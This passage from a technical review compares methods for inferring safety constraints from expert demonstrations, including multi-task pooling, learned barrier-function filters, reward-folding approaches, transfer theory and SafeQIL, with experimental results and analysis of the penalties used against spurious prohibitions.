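With one task, the budget is the expert's own cost under c. With several tasks, the budget is zero, and the constraint player may choose only cost functions under which every expert stays within budget. This excludes any constraint that even one expert violates, even if all the others satisfy it.

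The simplified model with δ set to 0 shows the effect on the path. In the first task, crossing the river, the learner spends 30% of its steps on the path and 10% on the lower bridge before it has any constraint, while the expert spends none on either. In the second task, fetching water from the bank at the end of the path, the expert and learner both spend 60% of their steps on the path and never use the lower bridge. The table pools equal amounts of data from the two tasks.

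| Round | Path, expert's share p | Path, learner's share q | Bridge, p | Bridge, q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 0% | 5% | φ falls on both |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | φ rises on the path |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | The learners match the experts |

After the first round, the network wrongly forbids the path, so the learner can't fetch water. The expert still fetches it, so p exceeds q there and the likelihood alone reopens the path. The bridge stays closed because no expert uses it. With only the first task, p would be zero on the path in every round, and the path would stay wrongly forbidden.

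Demonstrations of a second task can also reveal a true prohibition that demonstrations of the first don't show. But each new reward leads the learner to new states, and if no expert visits them, the network may classify harmless ones as forbidden.

To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, that would be 81 × 8 = 648 experts. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and instead assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An inequality in their proof then limits how often the learned constraint blocks the expert on a new task. With 1,000 candidate constraints, about 530 tasks are needed to keep that rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A tighter bound, which uses the fact that the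 chosen constraint permits every expert seen so far, reduces this to 94 tasks, compared with ten in their largest experiment.

### Straight lines and maze walls

The first experiments test simple constraints on one task, the simulated robot Ant. In one case Ant must keep its speed below 0.75, and in the other it must stay on one side of a slanted line. The learner has 20 demonstrations, and its constraint is a linear function of speed or position. Between the first and tenth rounds, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 to 0.006 for speed and from 0.052 to 0.000 for position. The policies earned more reward than the expert in both cases, with a lower true cost under the position rule and a slightly higher one under the speed limit. When the experimenters added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, though the policies still earned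 more reward than the expert and were as safe.

A straight boundary can't enclose an isolated harmless spot, so the narrow function class prevents many spurious prohibitions by itself. But the designer has to know in advance which quantity matters and that the boundary is straight.

The second experiment replaces the line with a deep network and hides the walls of a maze. The robot can pass through the simulated walls, but each step inside them incurs a cost of 1 that the learner never sees. Each of the ten tasks has its own goal in the rightmost column and two starting points. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would block more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and its policies matched the experts' reward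 and safety after one round. Kim and colleagues show maps but don't count the wrong cells, so we can't say how many spurious walls were left.

The maze result is good evidence for pooling data, since the single-task network had the same kind of loss. It doesn't show that pooling works without a penalty, because that loss contains one. The experimenters train the constraint by regression, with a target of 1 on the learners' states and −1 on the experts'. For a place with visitation shares p and q, the loss is

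q(1 − c)² + p(1 + c)² = (p + q) − 2(q − p)c + (p + q)c²

The middle term is the game's objective. The last term penalizes any nonzero cost wherever experts or learners go, so it is a squared version of the permissiveness penalty. The best output is (q − p)/(p + q) when q is larger than p. Kim and colleagues draw their maps with a cut-off of 0.5, which forbids a place only if q/p is at least 3. A penalty weight of 0.5 gives the same threshold for q/p when φ starts near 1.

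### Safety filters built from a learned constraint

Yang and Sibai use this method to train neural control barrier functions. A control barrier function B assigns each state a number that is at least zero inside a safe region. If every action satisfies an inequality that limits how fast B may fall, the system never leaves the region. When an action from a reference controller violates this inequality, a safety filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. Training B requires examples of states labeled safe or unsafe, and here the labels come from the learned constraint.

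The table compares filters trained on these labels with filters trained on true labels. Each entry gives the share of runs that reach the goal, then the share that end in a collision.

| Scenario | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot and a round obstacle | 80.6%; 0% | 86.2%; 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 99.8%; 0.2% | 99.4%; 0.6% |
| Car with limited steering | 97.6%; 1.8% | 99.6%; 0.3% |
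| Quadrotor | 77.2%; 17.1% | 98.0%; 1.5% |

The point robot was somewhat over-restricted. With its filter, it was as safe as with the one that had true labels, but it reached the goal less often. Its constraint map marks the obstacle correctly but also marks open ground further out as unsafe, as Yang and Sibai expected, because the expert's runs cluster around the obstacle. An older method, which treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, was far stricter, with no collisions but only 9.8% of runs reaching the goal. The quadrotor's result is harder to attribute to over-restriction because it also collided more often.

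These experiments don't directly test whether using several tasks helps. Each scenario has one type of reference controller, although the starting points and the point robot's goals vary. Yang and Sibai describe the multi-task version as a straightforward extension.

They also had to tune permissiveness by hand. They use the same regression loss as above and call a state unsafe when the output reaches a cut-off of 0.6, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on the scenario. With equal amounts of expert and learner data, those cut-offs correspond to limits on q/p of 4, 2.3 and 1.9. They report that performance is highly sensitive to the cut-off and suggest choosing it by a search on validation data.

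### Folding the constraint into the reward

The other challenge starts from a redundancy in the loop. During constrained training, the policy maximizes r − λc, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Only the product λc matters, so a multiplier of 50 with a cost of 2 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1 with a cost of 100. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) therefore drops λ and lets the network learn the scaled cost directly.

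They prove that this gives the same optimum if multiplying any allowed cost function by any nonnegative number yields another allowed one. A sigmoid network fails this condition because its output can't exceed 1. They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, solves the constrained problem when rewards and costs are all weighted sums of the same fixed features and the set of policies is compact. The second result doesn't cover neural networks whose features change during training, so the proof is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

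The basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. The improved version makes three changes. It replaces the clipping with an activation function that mostly discourages negative costs, plus a penalty of 0.1 times the average squared cost on the expert's steps. It uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. It also periodically resets the last layer of the cost predictor to keep early training from fixing its estimates too firmly.

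The charge on squared cost is a permissiveness penalty by another name. Hugessen and colleagues liken it to the term in the 2021 method but apply it only to the expert's data, reasoning that the expert's steps are safe and their cost should be zero. (Their displayed formula adds the charge to an objective that the constraint player maximizes, which would reward high costs. The loss in their algorithm listing has the opposite sign, and there the addition makes sense.)

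If we average everything over steps and hold the visits fixed, the best cost for a place the expert uses is 5(q/p − 1) when q > p. The table compares this with the other two penalties.

| Ratio of learner's to expert's visits | Averaged penalty, δ = 0.5, φ starting near 1 | Regression loss, cost from 0 to 1 | Squared cost on expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Permitted | 0.2 | 2.5 |
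| 4 | Forbidden | 0.6 | 15 |
| Expert never visits | Forbidden | 1 | Grows without limit |

The penalties treat rare behaviour differently, but none of them protects a place that the expert never visits.

### What the scores show

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on the five robots of the 2023 benchmark, with five training seeds. They chart four summary statistics: the mean, the median, the interquartile mean and the gap to the expert's level. The basic version had fewer violations than the maximum-entropy method, and the difference was significant on three of the four statistics. The improved version also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four.

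Replacing the clipping with a squared penalty helped most. Feasible reward rose significantly on three of the four statistics, with the largest gain on the two-legged Walker, while violations rose slightly but not significantly. A looser constraint would produce this pattern. But the change also swapped the activation function and removed the reward scaling, so the squared penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

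On HalfCheetah, the experimenters repeated the comparison when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The improved version earned more reward than the maximum-entropy method at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had almost no violations.

Besides dropping the multiplier, Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, while the published code they compared against uses proximal policy optimization. The older method did badly when they tried it with soft actor-critic. They found large differences between seeds and don't claim that their approach is always better. They did tune less, adjusting only the constraint network's learning rate for each robot.

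All these scores come from the robot and task used in training, where an overly strict constraint can go unnoticed. The 2021 adversarial baseline, which also adds a learned term to the reward, looked equally good until the transfer test.

### Reward corrections on a new task

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches in theory. Their analysis covers finite sets of states and actions, and a simulator that the learner can query anywhere, which also lets it estimate the expert's action at every state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is at most

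4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for a reward correction, and

γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for a constraint.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and R is the largest reward. The factor σ depends on the largest reward and cost, and grows when the expert's alternatives are nearly as good as its own choices. Leaving σ aside, the second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that constraint learning always needs more data.

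The extra samples make a form of minimality possible. Yue and colleagues require the learner to work out which of the actions the expert avoids would have earned more than the expert's own. The constraint must assign extra expected cost to all of those actions and to none of the other avoided ones. This rule needs no penalty weight to avoid constraining unrewarding behaviour, but it relies on knowing what the expert would do at states that no demonstration reaches.

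The reason to accept this drawback is that a hard constraint can transfer to a new environment where a reward correction fails. In their example, an unsafe route earns a reward of 2 and a safe one earns 1. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state lowers the unsafe route's reward to 0.5, so the learner takes the safe one. In a new environment, the unsafe route earns 2.5 before correction and the safe one earns 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe route's reward only to 1, so the learner takes it. A hard constraint would still rule out the unsafe route, as with the two bridges in the opening section.

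Their safety guarantee for constraints requires a hard constraint and covers only state-action pairs where violating it is advantageous in both the old and new environments. Under a soft constraint, the guarantee no longer holds because a policy can offset the cost elsewhere, although changes in the reward alone still can't cancel that cost.

A separate theorem bounds how much reward can be lost by using the transferred constraint. It assumes that the true constraint is unchanged, that every policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum probability, and that the new transitions resemble the old ones. It also assumes that the learned constraint performs nearly optimally for the new reward under the old transitions. Spurious prohibitions that matter for the new reward would violate this last assumption, so the theorem can't rule them out.

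In four grid worlds, Yue and colleagues raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Reward correction learned faster in the original worlds but produced unsafe policies in all the changed ones. Policies trained with the learned constraints kept constraint costs near zero in the changed worlds and reached the expert's reward.

In reply, Hugessen and colleagues propose learning the cost as part of the reward, then using it as a constraint on the new task with a new multiplier. In the example, the correction of −1.5 would become a cost of 1.5 with a budget of zero, and λ would rise until the policy avoided the unsafe route. So the counterexample is an objection only to leaving the correction in the reward after learning it there.

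But a budget of zero also forbids anything with a positive cost, however small. If training stops while the learner still visits a harmless place 1.5 times as often as the expert, that place keeps a cost of 2.5 in the table above and would be off limits on the new task. To prevent this, the designer has to pick a budget or a cut-off, which again means deciding how permissive the constraint should be.

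### Doing without a constraint altogether

Papadopoulos and Vouros go further and learn no constraint at all. They object that multiplying φ along a run allows a single doubtful step to rule out the whole run, which can make an agent too conservative. They also warn that, conversely, a high-reward run may look attractive even though φ is only about 0.5 at some steps.

Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state belongs to the demonstrations. Each step then counts as

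φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) ln φ(s)

A state with φ = 0.9 keeps almost all its reward. At φ = 0.5 the agent gets half the reward minus 0.35, and at φ = 0.1 it gets a tenth of the reward minus 2.07. A second term discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above the most similar demonstrated one. (The program in the paper minimizes cosine similarity, which would pick the least similar state, so the intended quantity is probably cosine distance.) An agent that enters unfamiliar states can still raise its expected value by returning to familiar ones.

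The table gives average reward, then average safety cost, on the four tasks described earlier. The imitation baseline gets its reward from a classifier and ignores the task's own reward.

| Task | SafeQIL | Imitation baseline | Unconstrained soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 5.3; 34 | 7.2; 45 | 27.5; 49 |
| Point robot, circling within a boundary | 27.1; 29 | 11.9; 34 | 58.8; 392 |
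| Car, pressing buttons | −3.8; 70 | 0.1; 98 | 19.5; 299 |
| Car, pushing an object | −0.6; 57 | 0.8; 88 | 1.5; 245 |

These results only partly support the complaint. On the two car tasks, SafeQIL lost much less reward than variational ICRL, but its cost was twice as high on the first task and about the same on the second. On the goal task, variational ICRL kept most of the unconstrained agent's reward, so it wasn't conservative at all there. SafeQIL gave up four-fifths of that reward to reduce cost by 30%. On the boundary task, the two methods earned about the same reward, and variational ICRL was safer.

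An ablation on the goal task doesn't settle which part of SafeQIL matters. Without the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost fell from 34 to 29 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3, but results varied much more between the three seeds. SafeQIL penalizes states for being missing from the demonstrations, so removing the explicit constraint doesn't remove the bias against undemonstrated behaviour.

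### With demonstrations of one task

A designer who has recordings of only the river crossing can't use the remedy that worked in the two-task example. Neither the penalty nor moving the cost into the reward protects the harmless path. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic counterfactuals can't replace the second task, because they provide evidence about what to forbid but never show that an unvisited place is safe. The designer can restrict the constraint to a simple shape, if there is reason to believe the true constraint has one, or ask the expert to demonstrate another task.

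The penalty is still useful in states the expert rarely visits, because it guards against the recordings missing those states by chance. A single-task dataset has no other expert whose recordings could fill the gap.

Pooling demonstrations from several tasks doesn't make the penalty redundant. If only one expert in ten uses the path, the path's share of the pooled data is a tenth of its share in that expert's own runs. With few recordings per task, a chance gap in the data is still likely. The likelihood term will usually reopen the path in a later round, but a penalty can keep it from closing at all.
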